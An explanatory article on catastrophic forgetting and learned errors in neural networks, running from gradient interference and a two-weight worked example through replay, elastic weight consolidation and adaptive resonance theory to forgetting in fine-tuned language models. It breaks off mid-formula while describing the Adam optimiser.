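# Overwritten knowledge and wrong training data: how machine-learning systems lose what they knew and spread errors

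## How training changes a neural network, and why new lessons disturb old ones

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts these weights to fit the answers in the data. Because the same weights hold everything the network has learned, training it on new data can damage earlier abilities. A sharp loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Training also does not check whether the answers in the data are true, so a network can learn errors from wrong data. The field of continual learning studies how a network could learn from a sequence of data sets, or from an unbroken stream, and keep what it learned before.

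### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. To produce an output, it multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple functions and repeats this over several layers. The weights usually start at random values, so the first outputs are useless.

Training improves them with examples. Most commonly, each example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the network should reproduce, such as "4" for a picture of a handwritten 4. Labels can be wrong. For example, a picture of a horse may be labeled "plane". A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. The label is the word that actually comes next, so a false sentence in the training text acts as a series of wrong labels.

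The loss is a number that says how far the network's answers are from the labels. For numerical answers a usual choice is the squared difference between the two. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, over and over:

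new weights = old weights − η∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient and η (eta) is the step size, or learning rate. Developers normally compute the gradient on a few examples at a time. Ren (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that a single such step is noisy and may even raise the total loss, but many steps together typically lead to a good solution. The label affects the gradient only through the loss, so a wrong label produces a gradient in the same way as a right one. If the network already answers correctly, the wrong label produces the larger gradient, because the gap between answer and label is wider.

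Large models usually go through this process in two phases. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes them as pretraining on large generic data sets and then fine-tuning on data closer to the intended use. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to the same weights, using fewer, more specific examples. If those omit the old examples, the loss contains no term for them, so gradient descent does nothing to preserve the answers the model learned from them.

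### Why a fact has no place of its own

Each weight in a neural network contributes to the answers for many inputs, and each answer depends on many weights. Changing weights to correct one answer can therefore change others, whereas an editor can correct one row in a table of facts without touching the rest. This sharing of weights also makes a network useful, because it lets the network give sensible answers to inputs that never appeared in training, such as a 4 in unfamiliar handwriting.

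*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) treats the benefit and the harm as two outcomes of one mechanism. Transfer occurs when learning one example improves the network's answer to another, and interference occurs when it makes that answer worse. The more weights two examples share, the greater the potential for both. A network that shared no weights between examples would avoid interference, but without transfer it would be little better than the table.

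Experiments from 1989 onwards refuted an early hope that new training would do little harm to what a network had already learned. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues conjectured in 1986 that the many small weight changes of new training would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

### When a step on new data harms old data

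Suppose that a network has learned some data A and then takes one small step of gradient descent on new data B. Write L_A and L_B for the losses on the two. The loss on A then changes by approximately

change in L_A ≈ −η ∇L_A·∇L_B

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the step on B also lowers the loss on A. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the loss on A rises. If they are at right angles, the product is zero. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same quantity and notes that A and B can be single examples, tasks or entire data distributions.

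The rule holds because the loss on A is approximately linear close to the current weights, and ∇L_A gives its slope in every direction. The step on B moves the weights by −η∇L_B, so the dot product of ∇L_A and this movement gives the approximate change in the loss on A. This ignores the curvature of the loss, which adds an error proportional to η². Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* that a step at right angles to the old gradients does no harm to first order, leaving only the curvature term.

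The curvature term matters in the case of most interest, when the network has learned A perfectly. L_A is then at its minimum and ∇L_A is zero, so the rule predicts that training on any B will do no harm. But training on B can still do harm. The first step moves the weights away from the minimum, and because of the curvature, ∇L_A is no longer zero. Further steps on B can then move the weights in a direction that increases L_A.

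### A worked example with two weights

Consider a model with only two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), which answers an input x = (x₁, x₂) with the dot product w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Let the correct weights be (1, 0), and suppose that the model has already found them. Three inputs are enough to show what happens next:

- A = (1, 0), with the right answer 1.
- B = (0.6, 0.8), with the right answer 0.6.
- C = (0.8, −0.6), with the right answer 0.8.

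Now someone trains the model on B alone, with the wrong label −1. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient is the error (answer minus label) multiplied by the input, and every step moves w along the direction of B. The error starts at 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6. Training stops when the answer at B reaches −1, by which point w has moved by −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to (0.04, −1.28).

The answer at A has fallen from 1 to 0.04, although the new data did not include A. The size of the fall depends on how much A overlaps with B. Their dot product is 0.6, so the answer at A falls by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. The dot product of C and B is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the answer at C stays at 0.8.

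With a step size of 0.1, the gradient rule predicts no change in the loss on A at the first step, because ∇L_A is zero, but the loss rises to about 0.005. At the second step, the gradients are (−0.096, 0) for A and (0.864, 1.152) for B. Their dot product is about −0.083, so the rule predicts that the loss on A will rise by 0.008. It does rise, but by 0.012.

One wrong label has ruined a neighbouring answer that was right. Training on B left the correct answer at C unchanged, but it would also have preserved a wrong answer there, such as 3. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) states the matching condition for a layer of a real network: the output for an old input stays the same if the change in the weights, multiplied by that input, is zero. For linear models, *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) analyses each new task as a projection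 of the weights onto the set of weights that solve it. The angles between tasks affect how much the model forgets, and across arbitrary orders of tasks, the amount ranges from nothing to arbitrarily much.

Correct data can do similar damage. If the model starts instead at w = (1, 0.5), it correctly gives 1 for A but gives 1.0 instead of 0.6 for B. Training on B alone with its correct label moves the weights to (0.76, 0.18), and the answer for A drops to 0.76. The weights (1, 0) would have fitted both A and B, but training on B alone stopped at the nearest weights that fitted B. Van de Ven and colleagues likewise point out that a deep network that forgets its first task when trained on two in sequence can learn both if their examples alternate, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

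### The same pattern in larger networks

Ren found the pattern of A, B and C in a network that reads handwritten digits. A single training step on a correctly labelled picture of a 4 raised the probability of the answer "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, and hardly affected the answer for a 0. Ren used a large step size to make the effect visible. Over a full training run, the pattern fades as the network nears its final state. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to language models during fine-tuning.

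Overlap can also temporarily move a network towards the correct answer. Ren tracked individual examples while a small network trained on artificial data in three classes. When an example had the wrong label, the network's answer first moved towards the true class because correctly labelled neighbours pulled it there. As the network learned those neighbours, their errors shrank and their pull weakened, so the answer turned towards the wrong label. Fine-tuning on B alone lacks this temporary protection because the data contains no such neighbours.

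Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, tested how well gradient overlap predicts forgetting over a whole course of training. The experiments used simulated electrical circuits in which the conductances of the resistors serve as weights. Each circuit first learned to output 1 for one pair of input voltages and 0 for another, then learned the reverse. The loss on the original task rose from 0.081 to 0.494 in a representative run, and by an average of 0.257 over twenty circuits. Ibrahim then varied the second task at random. The overlap of the gradients at the start of the second task had a correlation of −0.691 with the amount of forgetting, so less overlap tended to go with more forgetting. A cruder measure, the first new target minus the second, had a stronger correlation of −0.935. This difference is positive if the new task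 keeps the order of the old outputs and negative if it reverses that order. Ibrahim therefore calls gradient overlap a "local diagnostic" and not a complete theory. This is consistent with the worked example, in which the overlap at the first step was zero but the eventual damage was nearly total. The circuits are an extreme case, however, because no setting of the resistors could satisfy both a task and its reversal.

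### Three failures

The two-weight model can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can lose correct knowledge, as when its answer at A falls from 1 to 0.04. It can learn something wrong, as when its answer at B goes from 0.6 to −1. It can also keep an error despite an attempt to correct it, and a few more lines of arithmetic show how.

| Training | Weights | A (right: 1) | B (right: 0.6) | C (right: 0.8) |
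|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wrong label | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| On B alone, with label −1 | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Afterwards on A alone, with label 1 | (1, −1.28) | 1 | −0.42 | 1.57 |
| From the start on A and B together, with labels 1 and −1 | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose a user notices the bad answer at A and retrains the model on A with the right label. The answer at A recovers fully, but the answer at B is still wrong, and the answer at C, which the original error had not affected, is now wrong too. If the user had known that the error came from B, retraining on B with its right label would have returned the weights to (1, 0) and made every answer right. Overwriting can therefore remove an error as well as cause one.

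The last row of the table shows that preventing forgetting does not protect a model from learning wrong labels. Training on A and B together fully preserves the answer at A, but the model still learns the wrong answer at B, and the damage moves to C.

### Updates, and the price of stability

None of this happens while most models are in use. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed AI models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts have to build a new model from new data if the old one does not suit its surroundings. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* makes the same point about chatbots. Praise or correction in a conversation does not change the weights, and what looks like memory of a user is text in a separate database that the model can access. Some research designs are exceptions. In Google's Titans, for example, a small module changes its own weights during use while the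 core model stays frozen. In most deployed systems, though, overwriting happens during updates. Between updates, the weights keep any errors along with everything else the model has learned.

Developers can avoid some of this forgetting by retraining from scratch on all their data, old and new. Van de Ven and colleagues report that this is the usual practice in industry, despite its cost. The new model then learns from any wrong labels still in the data, just as the old one did.

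A network must be plastic enough to learn new things and stable enough to keep old ones, but measures that strengthen one property tend to weaken the other. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. In a test by Singh and colleagues, a network learned to tell apart five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. With ordinary gradient descent, it finished with 67.4% accuracy on the first pair and 91.0% on the last. With a method that permits only steps at right angles to stored gradients from earlier tasks, it finished with 99.9% on the first pair and 42.7% on the last, which is worse than guessing between two digits. A similar trade-off appeared in Ibrahim's circuits under a penalty for moving away from the old settings. The strongest uniform penalty cut average forgetting from 0.257 to 0.036, but the final loss on the new task rose from 0.192 to 0.456.

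## The addition network of 1989 and the remedies for forgetting

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen reported that a small neural network trained to add single digits lost its first set of sums almost as soon as it began to learn a second. They called the effect catastrophic interference. Researchers have since developed several ways to reduce it. All of them protect what a network learned first, including any errors.

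### The experiment

The network had 28 input units, a middle layer of 50 and an output layer of 24, where a unit is a node that holds one number. Hetherington and Seidenberg, who ran their own simulations of the task in the same year, show how it represented a sum such as 1 + 3 = 04. Each digit was coded by switching on three neighbouring units out of twelve, so 1 was 011100000000 and 3 was 000111000000. The other four input units stood for the operation. The codes for 1 and 2 share two of their three active units, so 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 share five of their six active digit units, although their answers differ. As in the two-weight model, changing the weights to correct one answer is likely to alter the other.

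McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts alone. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within one to five passes through the twos. After five more passes it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network could not answer any of the ones. Even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets with the same answers, went wrong during the first passes, so the damage did not require any contradiction between old and new labels.

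How much the network had lost depends on how forgetting is measured. The early studies counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how quickly a network could relearn the old material. A network that seemed to have forgotten everything often recovered it after brief retraining, although French notes that later work also found losses that were harder to reverse. Hetherington and Seidenberg also got very different simulation results from McCloskey and Cohen, and concluded that interference becomes excessive only under some conditions.

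### The comparison with human memory

McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic", according to van de Ven and colleagues, because the network forgot so much more than people do. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with an extra input to indicate which list was being tested. People still remembered about half of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that made the network forget almost all of it. The network could master both lists when it learned them together. Changing the number of hidden units, the learning rate or the length of the first training did not solve the problem.

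Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. He also found that as the networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones fell, or rose and fell irregularly, whereas people usually improve with study. These networks learn to reproduce their input as their output, and an item counts as familiar if the copy is close. French describes a later analysis by Sharkey and Sharkey, who called an extreme form of the problem "catastrophic remembering". A network that has learned enough patterns may learn to copy any input, after which every item seems familiar. This can happen even when the network has forgotten none of the studied items.

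Both papers took these results as evidence against using such networks as models of human memory. According to French, the papers suggested that the forgetting might be a fundamental limit of any design with a single set of shared weights, because the same sharing lets the network generalise.

Living learners can also show signs of catastrophic interference. Brashers-Krug and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, found such signs when people learned movements under some conditions, but not under others. French describes a similar result in rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The return to 40 seconds was no faster than the first change, and French calls complete forgetting of the original lesson "one reasonable interpretation" of this result. Rats that had learned both intervals in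 mixed trials could later switch between them quickly.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that mammals avoid the problem by having two memory systems. On their account, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then gradually passes them to the neocortex, which learns the structure that many experiences share. Several remedies for artificial networks follow a similar plan.

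### Replay

In replay, called rehearsal in the early literature, a developer stores old examples with their labels and adds some of them to each batch of new ones. Whenever a step on the new data worsens the old answers, the stored examples add a gradient that pushes the weights back towards values that fit both sets.

French reports that researchers tried many ways of choosing which old items to replay, and all of them reduced forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that keeping every example can take too much space, and that retraining on all earlier tasks can quickly become too computationally demanding. Keeping fewer examples reduces both problems but covers less of what the network learned.

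Robins devised a version in 1995 for when the old examples are no longer available. The developer feeds random inputs into the trained network and records its outputs. The developer then trains the network on these input-output pairs, called "pseudopatterns", alongside the new data. The pseudopatterns approximate the function the network has learned, so training on them helps preserve it. They work less well than the original examples, and French lists their quality as an open problem.

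### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation in 2017. It slows down changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and it does not need the old examples during new training. The method adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight number i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of the earlier training. F_i estimates how important that weight is to the earlier task. It comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's probabilities for its answers respond to a small change in the weight. The sum runs over all the weights. The developer chooses the number λ, which sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

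The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of a set of weights, given both old and new data, is proportional to the probability of the new data under those weights multiplied by the probability of the weights given the old data. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, with one term for each data set. The term for the old data is too complicated to compute exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve centred on θ*. The curve is narrow for important weights and wide for unimportant ones, and its negative logarithm gives the penalty.

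The two-weight model shows how this can help. When it started from the weights (1, 0.5), training on B alone with the correct label made its answer at A = (1, 0) wrong. For the model's squared-error loss, F_i is the square of the input's i-th entry, so the importances for A are 1 and 0. The penalty therefore holds the first weight near 1 and lets the second change. Training on B now ends at (1, 0), which gives the right answer for both inputs.

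If the old task depends on nearly every weight, the network has less room to learn. The method also has to store two extra numbers for each weight, and it treats the weights separately, so it overlooks combinations of changes that would leave the old answers intact. Someone also has to decide when one task ends and another begins, so that the program can record θ* and F. Van de Ven and colleagues note that many methods depend on such boundaries, although real data often changes gradually.

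### Added or separated capacity

A developer can also assign different parts of a network to different tasks. The simplest version gives each task its own network, so training on one task cannot affect another. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that this removes forgetting entirely if it is always clear which task the system faces. But the total size grows with every task, and no task benefits from what the system learned in another. A compromise is to share most of the network and give each task its own output layer, but training on one task can still interfere with what the shared part learned from another.

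Some early designs reduced the overlap within a single network. French's method, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the most active units in the middle layer and lowers that of the others. Each input then uses fewer units and shares fewer weights with other inputs. French writes that this greatly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. This sparse coding can also make a network worse at handling new examples and telling inputs apart. At the extreme, each item has its own unit, and the network resembles the table of facts that cannot generalise.

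Other designs separated new learning from old. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut gave each connection two weights, a "fast" one that changes easily and soon decays to zero, and a "slow" one that changes little but lasts. French doubted that this could support a long sequence of lessons. In 1997, French and, independently, Ans and Rousset used two networks, one for new material and one for long-term storage, which exchange pseudopatterns. These systems forgot gradually, but they required maintaining and training a second network.

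Sometimes a network needs no special design to avoid forgetting. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that interference disappeared if they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. New items then resembled what the network had already learned. Language models also begin with broad pretraining, but they can still lose abilities during fine-tuning.

### Protection for errors

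None of these methods checks whether the old answers are true. Suppose again that the two-weight model has learned the wrong label −1 for B, and that a developer who does not know about that label retrains it on A. The table shows where training ends under each remedy.

| Method while training on A | A (right: 1) | B (right: 0.6) | C (right: 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | −0.42 | 1.57 |
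| Replay of B with its stored label | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, λ = 10 | 0.25 | −0.87 | 0.97 |
| Separate weights for A | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Without protection, the new lesson happens to overwrite part of the error at B. Replay restores the error in full, because the stored example still has the label −1. Elastic weight consolidation keeps most of the error and also prevents the model from learning A properly. The weights (1, −2) would satisfy both labels, but the penalty acts on each weight individually and keeps the model from reaching them. Separate weights give the right answer at A and leave everything else unchanged, including the error.

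The remedies can also weaken a deliberate correction. If the developer trains on B with its correct label, 0.6, but keeps the penalty from the earlier training at λ = 10, the answer at B moves only from −1 to −0.73. Replaying the old label as often as the new one leaves the answer halfway between them, at −0.2. Separate weights for the correction help only if the system uses them to answer questions about B.

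Developers who have found the error can avoid this by deleting the example from the store or removing the penalty. Pseudopatterns are harder to clean because they reproduce whatever the network has learned, which can include an error from a record that has since been deleted. In a large network, the size of these effects will depend on how many correct examples surround the wrong one. Van de Ven and colleagues list tolerating noisy data, as well as preventing forgetting, as a requirement for continual learning.

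### Adaptive resonance theory

Stephen Grossberg, a researcher at Boston University who models brains and neural networks, regards most of these remedies as repairs to a faulty design. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), he compares them to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to the Earth-centred model of the solar system to make it work better. His alternative is adaptive resonance theory (ART), which he introduced in 1976 and developed with Gail Carpenter and others.

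An ART network sorts its inputs into categories. Each category has a prototype, which is a pattern of features that the network expects in its members. In the simplest version, where each feature is either present or absent, the network handles an input as follows:

1. The input activates the category that fits it best.
2. The network compares the input with the prototype of that category and keeps only the features that appear in both.
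3. It divides the number of shared features by the number of features in the input, and compares the result with a threshold called vigilance, written ρ.
4. If the ratio is at least ρ, the network accepts the category and adjusts its prototype towards the features that the two have in common.
5. If the ratio is below ρ, the network switches that category off and tries another. If no existing category passes, it starts a new one.

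Suppose an input has ten features and shares seven of them with a prototype. At a vigilance of 0.5 the network accepts the input into the category, but at 0.8 it continues searching. In a simulation of the first 20 letters of the alphabet, the network formed four categories at a vigilance of 0.5 and nine at 0.8. At a vigilance of 1, every letter has its own category. High vigilance protects old categories more strictly, but it uses more memory and yields narrower generalisations.

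The threshold prevents an input that fits a category badly from rewriting its prototype, though the prototype can still change within the limit. Carpenter and Grossberg tested the effect in 1987 by presenting four patterns repeatedly in the order A, B, C, A, D. Without the comparison step, the network put A in one category at its first appearance in each pass and in another at its second. With the comparison restored, the categories became stable. Grossberg presents this as evidence that the matching process prevents catastrophic forgetting. The result shows that the process is necessary in this design, but not that other designs must forget.

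### Grossberg's argument about life-or-death decisions

Grossberg criticizes deep learning, his term for the large networks that learn by the error-correcting method of McCloskey and Cohen's model. He calls it unreliable because at any stage of learning "an unpredictable part of its memory can collapse". He also calls it a black box because nobody can tell why it made a prediction or whether it will be right about related cases. He concludes that people making urgent medical and financial decisions "cannot confidently use an algorithm with these weaknesses", though he grants that fast computers and huge databases have partly overcome the instability.

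The first complaint applies to learning, so it does not affect a locked model, whose weights stay fixed in use. The model can still forget when developers update it, but they can test the new version on old cases before releasing it. These tests will miss any losses on cases they leave out, which matters if, as Grossberg maintains, nobody can predict which part of the memory will fail.

Grossberg objects to locking. In a list of 17 differences between ART and the standard training method, he counts the need to "externally shut off learning" as a fault of the standard method. He wants systems that keep learning in a world that changes unexpectedly, which a locked model cannot do. But the danger of locking is that the model's knowledge will become outdated, which is a different failure from suddenly forgetting what it has learned.

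Locking does not address the black-box complaint, on which much of the argument depends. In his lecture *Explainable and Reliable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), Grossberg complains that deep-learning systems cannot explain themselves. Directly afterward, under the heading of trust, he says that "no life or death decision" can rest with confidence on a deep-learning prediction. He brings up catastrophic forgetting later, as the reason for calling these systems unreliable. A network that never forgot anything would still not meet his standard for trust if nobody could explain its predictions.

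Wrong labels are a problem for his alternative too. ARTMAP, the version of ART that learns from labels, links categories of inputs to categories of answers. If its prediction differs from the supplied label, it raises the vigilance threshold just enough to reject the category it used, then searches for a better one or creates a new one. Carpenter, Grossberg and colleagues used ARTMAP to distinguish edible from poisonous mushrooms. If the network correctly predicts "poisonous" for a mushroom labelled "edible", the rule treats the correct prediction as the error. The network then looks for another category, which it can link to the wrong label, and the vigilance threshold protects that category like any other.

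This arrangement may limit the damage from a mislabelled mushroom, because the mushroom can end up in a narrow category of its own. In a network with shared weights, the same label could shift many answers. Grossberg also argues that ART copes with noisy data and ambiguous labels because it learns to attend to the features that reliably predict outcomes and to suppress the rest. This should help with scattered errors, but it is less likely to help if every mushroom of one species has the wrong label, because the features of that species then predict the wrong label perfectly.

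Grossberg's own theory, ART, begins from the problem of learned errors. In a 1980 thought experiment, he asked how a system can correct an error if none of its cells can detect it. He noted that a learner may pick up false cues in an undemanding environment and discover them only when the demands increase. ART corrects errors by reacting when an expectation fails to match what happens, so it can correct a false belief about mushrooms only after a later event contradicts that belief.

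The lecture supports ART with results from early tests, such as one on a medical database where ART was 96% correct and a statistical method was 60% correct. It also lists practical uses, including a system that retrieved part designs for the Boeing 777. These results show that ART worked on the problems of its time, but the early tests compared it with methods from the same period, so they do not show how it compares with current large networks.

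A better reason to trust ARTMAP in a hospital may be that people can inspect it. Its weights translate into rules of the form "if these features lie within these ranges, then predict this outcome". People could read a false rule about a mushroom, but not an error spread over the shared weights of a deep network. They would still need to know about the mushroom from another source to recognise that the rule was false.

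## Language models that lose old abilities when fine-tuned

Language models can forget catastrophically despite their broad pretraining. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, on medical exam questions. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. Most losses are much smaller, and their size depends on the training method, the learning rate and how far the new text differs from the old.

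### How much they forget

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and compared the fourteen new versions with the originals on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The mathematics collapse was the worst of the 126 results. Overall, 30 scores fell by at least three percentage points, 55 rose by at least that much, and 41 changed by less. Thirteen of the fourteen versions got worse on at least one benchmark. An average over all nine would hide much of this damage, because more scores rose than fell.

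A single benchmark score can also hide losses, since a model may forget one fact and learn another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. If a model scores 80% on a four-option test before training and 70% after it, about 6.7% of its first answers will have been lucky guesses. It will get about 30% of those questions wrong the second time, so guessing explains a change from right to wrong on 2% of all questions.

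Harmon and colleagues applied this count to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method that reflect common practice. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was often highest for questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics and logic often improved. Larger models tended to forget less. However, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics forgot a substantial amount in many subjects.

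This is far less forgetting than research on continual learning usually reports, perhaps partly because many of those studies train on one narrow task after another. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replay also works for language models, and that the original model can generate the old data, as with pseudopatterns. It also finds that forgetting depends on the model's capacity, the amount of data and the learning rates in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

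Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) also reports losses in ten closed models, but it doesn't explain how an outsider could have fine-tuned them, so those figures can't be used as evidence about the leading commercial models.

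### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers that developers supply. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion weights. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. As the RL versions improved on the new task, their scores on older benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT versions that reached similar scores on the new task did substantially worse on the older benchmarks than before training.

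Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model, q(y) is its probability after fine-tuning, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and gives a wrong answer the remaining 0.2. Training could cut the wrong answer to 0.01 and keep the ratio between the other two the same, for a divergence of 0.43. It could also raise the second answer to 0.98 and leave 0.01 for each of the others, for a divergence of 2.74. Either way, the model gives an acceptable answer 99% of the time. RL tends towards the first solution because it reinforces answers the model already gives, while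 SFT moves the model towards whatever answers the developers chose.

The clearest support for this account came from an experiment on a small image network. Researchers trained it to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would change the network least. When trained on those labels with SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with RL, which suggests that the choice of labels mattered more than the training method. In the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71% of the variation.

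Later tests make the rule look less general. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two models with seven to eight billion weights. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one data set but often with less on another, although each correlation used only six results. In their study of training with worked reasoning, Harmon and colleagues did not separate supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning because the two caused such similar patterns of forgetting.

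*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that SFT makes language models forget more than RL does, and traces the difference to how the model's original answers are distributed. In its simulations with bell curves, SFT could forget less than RL when those answers formed a single cluster, but RL forgot less when they formed several, which arguably resembles a real language model more closely. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that SFT can cause forgetting even if every training example is correct. The examples have a style as well as a meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

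### Damage to circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the difference inside the network. They used the same model as Shenfeld and colleagues and the same collection of science questions. Their study concerns attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier words into the processing of the current one. The model has 576 of them. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour, and the researchers searched for the circuit behind the model's chemistry answers as follows:

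1. They paired each chemistry question with an altered version, for example one with the answer options swapped.
2. They ran the model on both versions and recorded the output of every head.
3. They ran the original question again, but replaced the outputs of some heads with those from the altered version.
4. They trained a mask, with one number per head, to find a small set of heads whose replacement would produce the answer to the altered question.

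They repeated the search after fine-tuning and counted how many heads of the original circuit were still in the new one. They call the difference in damage between the two methods "differential circuit vulnerability".

| | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the chemistry circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Original circuit heads kept | 100% | 52% | 68% |
| Kept after one pass through the data, high-scoring runs | – | 63.5% | 69.8% |
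| Kept after two passes, high-scoring runs | – | 59.0% | 72.5% |

SFT learned the chemistry task faster than RL but disrupted more of the circuit. Among models that scored below 50% on the new task, the two methods did similar damage. Among those that scored above 65%, RL kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. Neither method concentrated its changes on the heads that had mattered most to the original model.

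Part of the gap comes from the size of the circuits. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. SFT's 52% is slightly above chance, while RL's 68% is well above it. The researchers do not report how closely two searches on the unchanged model would agree, so some of the apparent loss could come from variation between searches.

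The link to forgotten abilities is weaker still. The researchers list six benchmarks of older abilities, including common sense, factual accuracy and programming, and write that RL preserved these abilities better, but they do not publish the scores. They identified their circuit using chemistry questions, the new task, so a change in it might reflect a different way of doing chemistry rather than damage to other abilities. The comparison between RL and SFT is also uneven because the RL run continued training the SFT model.

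Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that the RL model had a larger KL divergence from the original model than the SFT model did. They take this as a sign that how close a model's outputs stay to the original's may not predict how much it forgets. But they measured divergence on the older tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues' rule is about divergence on the new task, so the result does not directly test the rule. It suggests that a model can change its answers considerably and still use many of the same heads.

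### Output embeddings of rare tokens

Counting the attention heads a model has lost does not show that losing them caused the forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tested what causes forgetting by freezing one group of weights at a time during training and measuring how much less the model forgot. In most of their tests, much of the forgetting came from the part of the final layer that handles words missing from the new data.

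Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The final layer holds a list of weights for each token, called its output embedding. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its internal state, h, with every output embedding and converts the results into probabilities. If the model assigns token t probability p_t, the gradient for that token's embedding is (p_t − 1)h when t is the right answer and p_t h when it is not. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so each step moves the right token's embedding towards h and all the others away from it. If a token never appears in the new data, training only moves its embedding away, and the model becomes less and less likely to produce it.

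These pushes are tiny, because p_t is tiny for a token that does not fit the text. They matter because developers commonly train language models with Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight:

change in weight = −η m / (√v + ε)

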